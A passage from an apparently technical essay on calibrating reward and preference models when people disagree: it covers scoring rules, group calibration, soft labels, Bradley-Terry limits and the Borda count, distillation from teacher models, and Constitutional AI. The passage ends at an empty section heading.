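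A tester therefore has to measure something besides calibration, and the Brier score already contains it. Group the pairs by forecast. Let $q_b$ be the forecast in group $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ the fraction of votes for A in that group, $w_b$ the group's share of all votes, and $\bar{y}$ the fraction of votes for A overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b w_b (q_b - \bar{y}_b)^2 \; + \; \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y}) \; - \; \sum_b w_b (\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2.$$

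The sum containing $q_b$ is the calibration error. The middle term depends only on the votes. The subtracted sum is the resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate pairs that A tends to win from pairs that A tends to lose. A constant forecast puts every pair in one group, so its resolution is zero.

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A on half of the pairs and 20 percent prefer A on the rest. The oracle, which outputs these shares, has a Brier score of $0 + 0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$. The grader that always outputs 0.5 gets $0 + 0.25 - 0 = 0.25$. Both have a calibration error of zero, so the difference of 0.09 comes entirely from resolution.

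If the shares are instead 60 and 40 percent, the oracle's resolution falls to 0.01 and her Brier score rises to 0.24, barely better than the constant grader's 0.25. The more evenly people split, the less a good grader can gain, which makes graders harder to test on divided questions. Resolution cannot exceed the variance of the vote shares, which is 0.09 in the first example and 0.01 in the second. A resolution of 0.008 would be poor in the first and excellent in the second, so a report should give the maximum next to the result.

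The choice of score can matter even between two perfectly calibrated forecasters. Foster and Hart construct a pair in which one does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on a different proper score. Publishing more than one proper score is safer when two graders are close.

### Is distance from the vote share a proper score?

Matching the vote share on every pair rules out the constant grader, and the distance that Baan and colleagues recommend seems a natural measure of this match. It is not a proper scoring rule, though they list this property among its advantages, and the mistake can change which grader ranks first.

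When a question has two answers, the distance between the forecast and the true share is the absolute error $|f(x) - v(x)|$. Nobody observes $v(x)$ directly, so a tester has to use the share in a panel instead. With a panel of one person, this error becomes the absolute loss, and a forecast of 1 has the lowest expected loss when the true share is 70 percent. Larger panels reduce the problem but do not immediately remove it, because the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the results the panel might produce. For a panel of five and a true share of 70 percent, the median result is four votes out of five. A forecast of 0.8 then has an expected error of 0.167, while a forecast of 0.7, the true share, has an expected error of 0.173.

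Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, give a definition that fits this problem. They call a distance $k$-proper if, with $k$ observations, a forecaster who reports the true distribution gets an expected distance at least as low as with any other report. The squared distance that corresponds to the Brier score is $k$-proper for every $k$. With two answers and a panel of $n$ people, its expected value is

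$$E\left[(q - \hat{v})^2\right] = (q - v)^2 + \frac{v(1 - v)}{n},$$

where $q$ is the forecast, $v$ the true share and $\hat{v}$ the panel's share. The panel's size affects only the second term, which the forecaster can't influence, so $q = v$ is always best. Another distance they examine, the area between two cumulative distributions, is generally proper only in the limit of many observations. If we code the two answers as 0 and 1, that area is exactly $|q - \hat{v}|$.

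With 100 votes, the error from limited panel size is slight. The median vote count is always within one vote of the expected number, so for two answers the best forecast is less than one percentage point from the expected share. This objection therefore doesn't undermine Baan and colleagues' ChaosNLI figures, but it matters for the many preference datasets with one to five votes per pair.

Absolute error has a second defect, which remains even if the tester knows every vote share exactly. Suppose a grader can't distinguish three pairs and so must give them all the same forecast, and the true shares for A are 90, 90 and 30 percent. A forecast of 0.7 is calibrated, because the average share is 70 percent, and its average absolute error is 0.267. A forecast of 0.9 has a lower average absolute error, 0.2, although it overstates average support for A by 20 points. Squared error is lowest at 0.7.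 *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) makes the same point with simulated forecasts: a valid measure of this type must give the lowest expected distance at the average, which is true of squared distance and the distance based on the log score but not of absolute distance.

Absolute distance is fine for describing how large the errors are, because a result like "off by 22 points on average" is easy to understand. Squared distance or the log score is better for choosing between graders or training them.

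### Calibration within groups

Suppose a population has two camps of equal size, and 90 percent of one camp and 30 percent of the other prefer answer A. A's overall vote share is then 60 percent. A grader that gives A a probability of 0.6 matches the overall vote share but not the share in either camp. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has this limitation, because a collection of votes may contain subpopulations that its overall vote share doesn't represent.

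Calibration within groups asks for more. For every group $g$ and every probability $p$,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f = p, \; G = g) = p.$$

The groups can be kinds of question, such as abortion and gun control, or kinds of people. Calibration is straightforward to check across kinds of question, because each pair has a known topic that the grader can take into account. Across kinds of people, a grader given only the two answers must make the same forecast for everyone, so the forecast can't be right for both camps on the pair above unless the grader also has information about whose vote it is predicting.

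Even this stricter definition only requires forecasts to be right on average. Suppose there is a second pair on which the camps swap sides, with 30 percent of the first camp and 90 percent of the second preferring A. A forecast of 0.6 on both pairs meets the definition within each camp, because each camp's votes average 60 percent across the two pairs, but it is 30 points off for each camp on each pair. Resolution therefore has to be measured within groups as well.

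Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, train models to be calibrated within "value groups." On whether to wake a boyfriend who sleeps too long, for instance, one group's judgments might rest on care and duty and support waking him, while another's rest on dignity and autonomy and oppose it. The researchers form the groups in three ways: by clustering the written reasons behind judgments, by using an established list of values, or by using the annotator's background, such as age and ethnicity. The third method groups people, but the first two group judgments, so the same person can judge one case from a concern for safety and the next from a concern for freedom.

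The model learns a set of numbers for each group and adds them to its numerical representation of the text. For comparisons between two answers it uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate temperature for each group:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A(g) - r_B(g)}{u_g}\right).$$

Both the scores and the temperature $u_g$ can differ between groups, so the model can rank answers differently for different groups and make more confident predictions for some groups than for others.

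To check calibration, Parappan and Henao sorted each group's forecasts into ten bins, plotted observed frequencies against forecasts and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. They used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which another team had labelled with seven value classes. A baseline without value groups had an average slope of 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between groups. Parappan and Henao's method had an average slope of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. It picked the preferred answer in 64 percent of pairs, compared with 61 percent for the baseline.

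This is good evidence that a preference model can be calibrated across kinds of comparison. It is weaker evidence that a model can be calibrated across moral camps. That dataset assigns its value labels to whole comparisons, so the test doesn't show that the model can correctly predict the judgments of two groups that disagree about the same pair.

Their other datasets include different judgments of the same item, but some of the results on those datasets depend on how the group is assigned. When the groups come from written reasons, the researchers use the reason behind a judgment to select the group at test time. Someone who explains that her boyfriend has a right to sleep has largely revealed her answer. In one dataset about duties, knowing the group removed an average of 85 percent of the disagreement on an item, and much of that reduction may come from reasons that reveal the judgment.

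Background information explains less of the disagreement. In a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations that 60 people each rated for safety, grouping raters by gender alone removed 2 percent of the disagreement, and grouping them by gender, ethnicity, age, country and education removed 51 percent. Part of that increase is probably mechanical, because splitting 60 raters by five traits leaves only a few people in each group to disagree. Calibration in these background groups did improve, from an average slope of 0.74 for a model trained on majority labels to 1.02.

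Someone must also specify the group whenever a model of this kind makes a forecast. Parappan and Henao suggest that a user could choose her values from a list or write down her reasons. A forecast for the whole population is the average of the group forecasts weighted by group size, as in $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and the weights must come from a survey or a census. Some researchers avoid specifying groups by training several graders whose split of opinion is meant to match the public's.

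### More than two answers

Developers often have a grader compare four or more answers at once, for instance when they generate several and keep the best. The grader then forecasts how people would rank the answers, and this forecast can be calibrated in several ways. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) shows how these ways relate to each other.

| Type of calibration | What must match the observed frequencies |
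|---|---|
| Full-rank | Every complete ranking, among cases with the same forecast for all rankings |
| Rankwise | Each complete ranking, among cases that gave that one ranking the same probability |
| Sub-$k$ | The order of any $k$ chosen answers; pairs are $k = 2$ |
| Top-$k$ | Which answers take the first $k$ places, and in what order |

Full-rank calibration is strictly stronger than all the others. None of sub-$k$, top-$k$ and rankwise calibration implies either of the other two. Sub-$k$ and top-$k$ calibration also have weaker versions, defined on the probability of one partial ranking at a time. For pairs, the weaker and stronger versions are the same, because the probability that A beats B determines the probability that B beats A.

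One of their counterexamples can be illustrated with three answers to a political question, from the left, the centre and the right. Suppose that all six possible rankings are equally common among the public. A model instead forecasts that one third of people rank the answers left, centre, right, another third rank them right, centre, left, and one twelfth hold each of the four remaining rankings. Every pairwise forecast is 50 percent, which is correct, so a developer who checked only pairs would find no error. But the model describes a public that consists mostly of two opposed camps, which do not exist. It also gives the centre answer a one in six chance of being a person's favourite, when the true figure is one in three.

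Conversely, in another of their examples, the model correctly gives each of three answers a one-third chance of coming first, but gives one answer a 67 percent chance of being preferred to another when people split evenly between the two. A preference model that passes a test on best-of-four choices may therefore still give wrong probabilities for pairs, which are what raters usually judge.

One dataset in the paper does contain real political division. It holds 170 rankings of six German parties, along with the survey answers that the models used to predict them. A method that fitted a separate yes-or-no model to each pair of parties was the best calibrated on pairs, but its calibration became poor when the researchers converted its pairwise forecasts into forecasts of whole rankings. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule to rankings by giving each option one score,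 was also generally poorly calibrated. With only 170 rankings these comparisons are rough, but they fit the earlier worry that one score per answer is too simple to describe how people choose.

Thies and colleagues also tested existing reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Each item has a prompt and four responses, and the researchers converted a model's four scores into probabilities that each response is best. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for items about safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The printed formula divides each response's reward by the sum of the four rewards. For models trained with the Bradley-Terry rule, this is correct only if "reward" means the exponential of the usual score, so anyone repeating the test should check that step first.

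We can learn little from this result about calibration on divided questions. Every item in the test has one response marked as correct, and the researchers left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several responses can be correct. Some safety items may well divide people, but the test compares forecasts with an answer key, not votes. A grader that gives the marked response a probability of 0.99 and is right 99 percent of the time would have almost no calibration error on this test. If it also gave 0.99 to the majority's answer on an abortion question where people split 60 to 40, it would be 39 points too high, and this benchmark could not detect the error.

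## What training on soft labels preserves and what it loses

When a developer records only the majority's choice as the label, a grader can end up giving 0.99 to an answer that only 60 percent of people prefer, because the labels leave out the other 40 percent. With enough votes and a flexible enough model, training on soft labels produces forecasts that match the vote shares. Training on individual votes does the same, so it matters most that the developer keeps the minority's votes.

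### The best score gap for a 7 to 3 split

Training on soft labels uses a penalty called cross-entropy. It is the log score averaged over the two possible choices, with the soft label as the weight. If $t$ is the soft label for answer A and $d = r_A - r_B$ is the gap between the two scores, the penalty is

$$L(d) = -t \ln \sigma(d) - (1 - t) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big).$$

Its slope is

$$L'(d) = \sigma(d) - t,$$

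the forecast minus the label. The slope is negative while the forecast is too low and positive once it is too high, so the penalty is lowest where $\sigma(d) = t$. Solving for the gap gives

$$d^* = \ln \frac{t}{1 - t}.$$

When seven people choose A and three choose B, the best gap is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, which gives a forecast of 70 percent for A. The penalty is still 0.611, because no single forecast can match all ten choices.

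The developer could instead enter the ten votes as ten separate comparisons, each labeled 0 or 1. The seven labeled 1 each add $-\ln \sigma(d)$ to the total penalty, and the three labeled 0 each add $-\ln(1 - \sigma(d))$. The total is ten times $L(d)$ with $t = 0.7$, so the best gap is again 0.85.

With a majority label, by contrast, $t = 1$ and the slope is $\sigma(d) - 1$, which is negative at every finite gap. The penalty therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.357 at a gap of 0.85 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. The gap stops growing only because training ends or the developer also penalises large parameters. The final forecast then reflects those choices and doesn't measure how many people voted for B. Temperature scaling with majority labels has the same flaw, and Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that its error grows as annotators disagree more.

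### Labels that average to the vote share

The equivalence between one soft label and ten votes is a special case of a broader result. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) let raters use any set of labels between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie. For a given forecast, the penalty is linear in the label, so the expected penalty depends only on the average label for the pair. Every labelling scheme whose labels average to the vote share therefore has the same optimal forecast. For example, a vote share of 80 percent could be matched by 60 percent of raters answering "A is better" and 40 percent answering "same", because $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

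Graded answers can easily break this condition. Suppose a scale codes "slightly better" as 0.75 and "much worse" as 0. On some political question, 60 percent of people find A slightly better than B, and 40 percent find it much worse. The average label is $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$, so the trained model predicts that 45 percent of people prefer A, when 60 percent do. The average mixes how many people prefer A with how strong people's preferences are. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer the answer. This gives the label the right meaning, but raters must then guess public opinion instead of reporting their own, and they may guess badly on divided questions.

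Discarding weak preferences can do similar damage. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's language model Llama 3 collected four strengths of preference, merged the two strongest and dropped the rest. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A, but only a third of them strongly, while the other 40 percent all strongly prefer B. Without the weak preferences, B has twice as many votes as A, and the model learns to predict that 33 percent of people prefer A.

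### Few raters, overfitting and new topics

The expected penalty used above assumes unlimited votes. With a panel of five and a true vote share of 70 percent, all five raters agree about 17 percent of the time. The soft label is then 0 or 1, and training on it pushes the gap towards infinity, just as training on a majority label does.

A preference model usually averages out such accidents, because it has to fit many similar pairs with the same parameters. But a large network that sees the same data repeatedly can memorise the accidents. In the extreme case of one vote per pair, it would forecast 0 or 1 on every training pair, even though forecasting the vote share would minimise the expected penalty. This kind of overfitting produced the overconfident image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied.

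Averaging more votes into each label leaves less chance variation for a model to memorise. A single vote on a pair that splits people 70 to 30 has a variance of 0.21, and the average of ten votes has a variance of 0.021. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise. They also trained preference models on labels with two, three and five levels and on exact preference probabilities. Finer labels gave higher accuracy, both on data like the training set and on data from elsewhere. Soft labels therefore have a practical advantage over single votes on the same pairs, even though both have the same optimum.

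The optimum also holds only for the kinds of pairs in the training data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained a simple preference model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, then tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels on 82 percent of pairs, while two models trained on safety-focused datasets agreed on 74 and 75 percent. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure accuracy against that model, not calibration against people. Still, if a grader picks the wrong answer more often on unfamiliar topics, we have little reason to trust its probabilities there.

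### One score for each answer

Suppose that votes are unlimited, the topics are familiar and the labels average to the vote shares. The forecasts can still be wrong, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer only one score. Pukdee and colleagues work out what training does in that case. Apart from a constant, the expected penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} w_{ij} \, D\big(v_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

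where $w_{ij}$ is the fraction of comparisons spent on the pair, $v_{ij}$ is the share of people who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the extra log score that a forecaster pays, on average, for reporting something other than the true share. If some set of scores reproduces every vote share, the sum can reach zero and the best fit recovers the shares. If no set does, the best fit is a compromise that favours the pairs raters compare most often.

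Cycles are the clearest case where no set of scores can agree with every majority. Suppose a chatbot gives three answers on how a town should spend its spare money: cut taxes (A), repay debt (B) or build a clinic (C). A third of residents rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each resident's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can agree with every majority if and only if there is no such cycle, and notes that three raters are enough to create one.

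If each majority in the cycle is 60 percent and raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The model then forecasts 50 percent for every pair, which is off by 10 percentage points. Its average log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.673 for perfect forecasts, so a developer watching only the training loss might not notice the error.

Even when preferences don't form a cycle, matching the vote shares for two pairs can force a wrong forecast for a third, as in the earlier example of answers that differ in tone and politics. If 70 percent of people prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, a model that matches both shares multiplies the odds and forecasts 49 to 9 for A over C, or about 84 percent. If people actually split evenly between A and C, and each pair is compared equally often, the best fit misses all three shares. It forecasts 57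 percent for A over B, 57 percent for B over C and 63 percent for A over C. If the developer instead has raters compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the forecasts become 51, 51 and 52 percent, even though people's preferences are the same.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial data with 16 items. When the vote shares came from a set of scores, the average forecast error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072. When no set of scores could produce the shares, it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The model approached the best available scores in both cases, so most of the extra error came from the Bradley-Terry rule. The size of this error for real political answers depends on how people's rankings vary, which can't be learned from artificial data.

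The limit also depends on how many answers each prompt has. If raters see only two answers to a prompt, a flexible model can give that pair any gap, so using one score per answer doesn't restrict it. The restriction appears when there are three or more answers to the same prompt, as when a developer generates several and keeps the best. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry rule holds if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected answers arise independently of each other. It may not hold for data in which someone produced the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

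### Training ranks answers by their average win rate

The compromise still preserves something. At the best fit, the slope of the total penalty is zero for every score. If raters compare all pairs equally often, this means that for every answer $i$,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} v_{ij}.$$

An answer's average forecast against all the others equals its average vote share against them. In the example with an even split between A and C, A's true shares were 70 and 50 percent and its forecasts were 57 and 63 percent, so both average 60 percent.

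Raising an answer's score raises all of its forecasts, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest average vote share. Ranking answers by this average is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference models rank answers by Borda count whenever their input lacks something that affects people's choices, which the paper calls hidden context. The rater's identity is one example, and it may be the most important one on moral and political questions.

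The Borda count can rank one answer above another that most people prefer. For example, suppose there are three answers about abortion, where A argues for one side, B describes both sides, and C is vague. Sixty percent of people like A best and the other 40 percent like it least, while 90 percent prefer B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these vote shares in a proof. The best-fitting scores give the forecasts on the right.

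| Pair | Vote share | Best Bradley-Terry forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

A's average share is 60 percent and B's is 65 percent, so B gets the higher score. The model therefore predicts that most people prefer B to A, when in fact 60 percent prefer A. It would have predicted that 60 percent correctly if the data had contained only A and B. Adding C changed the prediction, although the data on C contain no information about how people choose between A and B.

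A forecast of 46 percent is bad for a vote that goes 60 to 40, and better labels can't improve it because the fit already uses the exact vote shares. One could still defend the ranking, since nobody likes B least.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each answer any score, and that every pair is compared equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies rankings of AI models by votes, notes that the match with the Borda count may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. If raters in the example compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the forecast for A over B would rise to 58 percent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real preference models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise across prompts, which obscures the underlying rule. A developer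 can therefore assume that training pushes a grader towards the Borda ranking, but not that a particular grader ranks answers that way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a sign of this pooling in a real dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was more harmless, but the preference model's input doesn't show which criterion they used. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies and, for each prompt, paired a harmful reply with a safe one. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher in 52 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25 percent for a model trained on both. The result fits the theory, though other ways of averaging two goals could also produce a figure in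 between. To address the problem, the researchers propose a model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose everyone who likes A best claims to prefer C to B. B's share against C drops from 90 to 30 percent, its average falls to 35 percent, and A takes first place even though nobody has changed their vote on a pair that includes A. A group of politically motivated raters could do this, and the vote shares in the training data would no longer measure what people prefer.

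### Label smoothing adds the same doubt everywhere

Label smoothing is a training technique that produces soft labels without counting votes. It replaces every 1 with a number such as 0.95 and every 0 with 0.05. This caps the best gap at $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94, and so discourages extreme forecasts. But it adds as much doubt to questions everyone agrees on as to questions that divide people. The table gives the forecast for A that minimises the expected penalty under different labels.

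| Training labels | Everyone prefers A | 60 percent prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares or single votes | 1 | 0.60 |
| Majority labels | 1 | 1 |
| Majority labels with smoothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Single votes with smoothing | 0.95 | 0.59 |

Smoothing majority labels doesn't recover the share of people who disagreed with the majority. Smoothing single votes only slightly shrinks the difference between the two pairs. With smoothed labels of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, a 60% vote share becomes an average label of $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$.

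With the right amount of smoothing, a model trained on majority labels can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Suppose everyone prefers A on half of the pairs and 60 percent prefer A on the rest. If a developer smooths the majority labels to 0.8, the model learns to forecast 0.8 on every pair. Its ECE against randomly drawn votes is zero because A's average vote share is 80 percent, but each forecast is 20 points away from the vote share on that pair.

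Experiments with images support the distinction between human disagreement and artificial doubt. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected new human labels for pictures of handwritten digits and separated the effect of correcting wrong labels from the effect of recording how much people disagree. Human soft labels improved accuracy somewhat, but their larger benefit was better calibration on difficult pictures. Unlike models trained on synthetic soft labels, models trained on human ones were uncertain about the same pictures as people were. However, a blurry digit has a right answer, so these disagreements are closer to mistakes than to differences in values.

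### Training on the full range of ratings

Many datasets on subjective questions contain ratings of single texts instead of choices between two. Developers often average these ratings or reduce them to a yes or no. Averaging makes ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 look the same as four ratings of 3, although only the first text divided its raters. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that simplifying ratings in these ways is a cause of miscalibration. It proposes training models to predict how the ratings are spread over the scale. Across several subjective tasks, this brought predictions closer to the distribution of human judgments and improved calibration. The models predicted about as well as those trained on averaged or simplified ratings, and sometimes better. They also needed much less correction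 after training, which we would expect if the simplified labels had caused much of the error.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) shows how such training can work. If five people rate a text 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the target is 20 percent for 0, 60 percent for 1, 20 percent for 2 and 0 percent for 3 and 4. One training loss turns this into four yes-or-no questions about whether a rating is above 0, above 1, above 2 and above 3, with targets of 80, 20, 0 and 0 percent. The derivation for the 7 to 3 split applies to each question separately, so the best forecasts are again the observed shares.

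Another loss, the earth mover's distance, measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn the forecast into the target, so it treats mistaking a 3 for a 4 as a smaller error than mistaking a 0 for a 4. But its basic form, the area between the two cumulative distributions, can favour a forecast other than the true distribution when only a few people have rated each text.

A model that perfectly predicts the distribution of ratings for each answer may still be unable to forecast how people would choose between two answers. Suppose half of the raters give answer A a 4 and half give it a 2, while half give answer B a 3 and half give it a 1. If the people who gave A a 4 also gave B a 3, everyone prefers A. If they instead gave B a 1, and the other half gave it a 3, the vote splits evenly. The rating distributions are the same in both cases. Evidence from rating tasks supports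 keeping disagreement in the labels, but a grader that compares answers needs votes on pairs or ratings linked to individual raters.

### Moving soft labels to the wrong pairs

If soft labels help because they show which pairs are close, moving them to the wrong pairs should remove the benefit. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* on about 100,000 comparisons. Each pair had a soft label between 0.905 and 0.995 in favour of the recorded choice. The label combined that choice with a small model's estimate of how clear it was. The researchers trained one group of preference models on these labels unchanged, a second on labels shuffled among pairs from the same source, a third on each source's average label, which amounts to label smoothing, and a fourth on hard labels. The overall average label was about 0.96 in each of the first three groups.

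The next table shows the results for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second column gives the average size of the score gap on new pairs, relative to models trained on hard labels. For the third column, the researchers first corrected each model with a temperature fitted on separate pairs.

| Training labels | Relative score gap | Log score after temperature correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
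| Hard labels | 1.000 | 0.5142 | 73.6% |
| Soft labels on their own pairs | 0.896 | 0.5135 | 73.6% |
| Shuffled soft labels | 0.818 | 0.5145 | 73.6% |
| Average label everywhere | 0.829 | 0.5152 | 73.5% |

Shuffling the labels consistently shrank the score gaps without making the models noticeably less accurate. The same happened with four other training objectives, where the relative gap fell by 0.064 to 0.095, and with three new shuffles, where it fell by 0.071 to 0.081.

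The derivation explains why shuffled labels and average labels gave similar results. The penalty is linear in the label, so a label unrelated to its pair has the same effect on average as the mean label. Shuffling therefore turns informative soft labels into a noisy form of label smoothing.

Little of the difference remained after temperature correction. Soft labels left on their original pairs beat shuffled ones by 0.001 in log score, and the confidence interval included zero. For comparison, forecasting 60 percent on a pair with a true vote share of 70 percent worsens the log score by about 0.022. The unshuffled labels did slightly better under all five training objectives, but every interval included zero. The shuffle mostly changed the overall scale of the scores, which a developer can correct with a single number.

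The soft labels did contain information about difficulty. Models trained on hard labels chose correctly 57 percent of the time on the half of the pairs with the lower labels, and 90 percent of the time on the other half. This information probably added so little because the models could already learn it from the recorded choices. Across many similar pairs, training on single choices leads to the same optimum as training on vote shares.

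The experiment is weaker evidence about divided questions than it seems. A model's estimates, rather than a panel's votes, determined how the labels differed, and no label was near 0.6. Lin and colleagues also scored the forecasts against one recorded choice per pair, so they couldn't check whether a forecast matched the vote share on a particular political question. A much stronger test would repeat the shuffle with labels from large panels, on pairs that range from unanimous to evenly split.

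An accurate extra signal can help more when it adds information that the choices lack, such as strength of preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by a sign of strength, such as how quickly a person answered or how many annotators agreed, and trains the model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. It uses only the order of the signals within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator, because some people answer faster than others. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons. A control with shuffled response times showed that the gain came from the information in those times.

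Agreement among annotators is a poor sign of strength on a question like abortion, where people disagree and most of them feel strongly.

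## Soft labels taken from another model

Large panels are expensive, so developers often get soft labels from another model, called the teacher. They show the teacher two answers, obtain a probability that the first is better, and train a preference model, called the student, on that probability as if it were a vote share.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from a language model. A developer can ask for a verdict many times and average the results, ask the model to state a number, or read the probabilities it assigns to the symbols for each verdict. If the labels come from a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula converts its two scores into a probability. These methods can give different results. For example, a model might pick A in nine runs out of ten but state 0.7 when asked for the probability.

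### Copying the teacher's error

A student's forecast can be wrong about people because the student differs from the teacher or because the teacher differs from people. If $v$ is the vote share for A, $t$ the teacher's label and $s$ the student's forecast, then

$$s - v = (s - t) + (t - v).$$

Training on the teacher's labels reduces only the difference between the student's forecast $s$ and the teacher's label $t$. As with the 7 to 3 split, the penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the label, so a student that minimizes it has $s = t$ and the same error as the teacher.

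Suppose the teacher is overconfident and its score gaps are twice as large as the vote shares justify.

| Vote share for A | Teacher's label | Perfect student's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 69% | 9 points |
| 70% | 84% | 84% | 14 points |
| 80% | 94% | 94% | 14 points |

A developer who checks the student against fresh labels from the teacher will find no error, but the student's ECE against randomly drawn votes is 0.13 if the three kinds of pair are equally common. A less accurate copy of the teacher, with gaps only half as large, would match the public exactly.

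A flawed teacher can still give a useful label for a single pair. If people split 60 to 40, the share in a panel of $n$ people has an average squared error of $0.24/n$. A teacher that is off by 10 points has a squared error of 0.01, so its label is as accurate as a panel of 24. If it is off by 30 points, its label is less accurate than a panel of three.

When the student trains on many pairs, the chance errors of small panels largely cancel out, but a teacher's consistent errors do not. If a teacher gives 20 points too much to every answer favouring one political party, the student learns that error more exactly as it trains on more labels. Some teacher errors are easy to remove. If the teacher tends to favour whichever answer comes first, the developer can ask about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities.

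Labels from language models trained as judges may overstate agreement on divided questions because of how developers train them. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the dominant method rewards a judge when its final verdict matches the one recorded in the data. Like the absolute loss, this reward favors treating the majority verdict as certain. If the recorded verdict is A for 60 percent of pairs of some kind, a judge that always chooses A earns the reward 60 percent of the time, while one that chooses A 60 percent of the time earns it only 52 percent of the time. A developer who averaged repeated verdicts from a judge that had learned the better strategy would get a label near 100 percent for A.

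A more capable teacher doesn't necessarily match human judgments more closely either. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in language-model judges, points out that better perception does not determine whose standards a judge should follow. A teacher could recognise every argument in two answers about abortion and still weigh those arguments in a way that few people do.

### Constitutional AI

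In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human labels with a model's probabilities on a large scale. They wanted to train a harmless chatbot without asking people which responses were harmful, so they wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, and used a language model to apply it.

The process started with 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these, and a language model had generated the rest. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote two responses. A separate language model, the feedback model, then received the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Another was to choose the less harmful response, but not one that was too preachy.

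The researchers took the probabilities that the feedback model would answer A or B and rescaled them to add up to 1. If it gave A 0.30 and B 0.10, for example, the soft label for A was 0.75. They mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its scores to train chatbots. Crowdworkers found these chatbots less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained on human labels of harm.

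Because the principles were drawn at random, the student learns to predict an average over principles rather than over people. If half the principles led to a label of 0.9 on some kind of pair and the other half to 0.5, the student would learn to predict 0.7. The average is also fairly arbitrary, since the researchers chose the 16 principles ad hoc and many were similar. But they found that using several principles made the preference model noticeably more robust than using one.

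Bai and colleagues report that soft labels led to "much better results" than hard ones, a qualitative judgement for which they give no figures. They suspect that the soft labels helped because they were fairly well calibrated. But Lin and colleagues found that score gaps shrank even when they moved soft labels to the wrong pairs, and smaller gaps alone might produce a better-behaved chatbot by weakening the pressure towards extreme responses. Without a similar shuffle, we can't tell from the 2022 result whether the information in the labels mattered.

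### Reasoning and clamped labels

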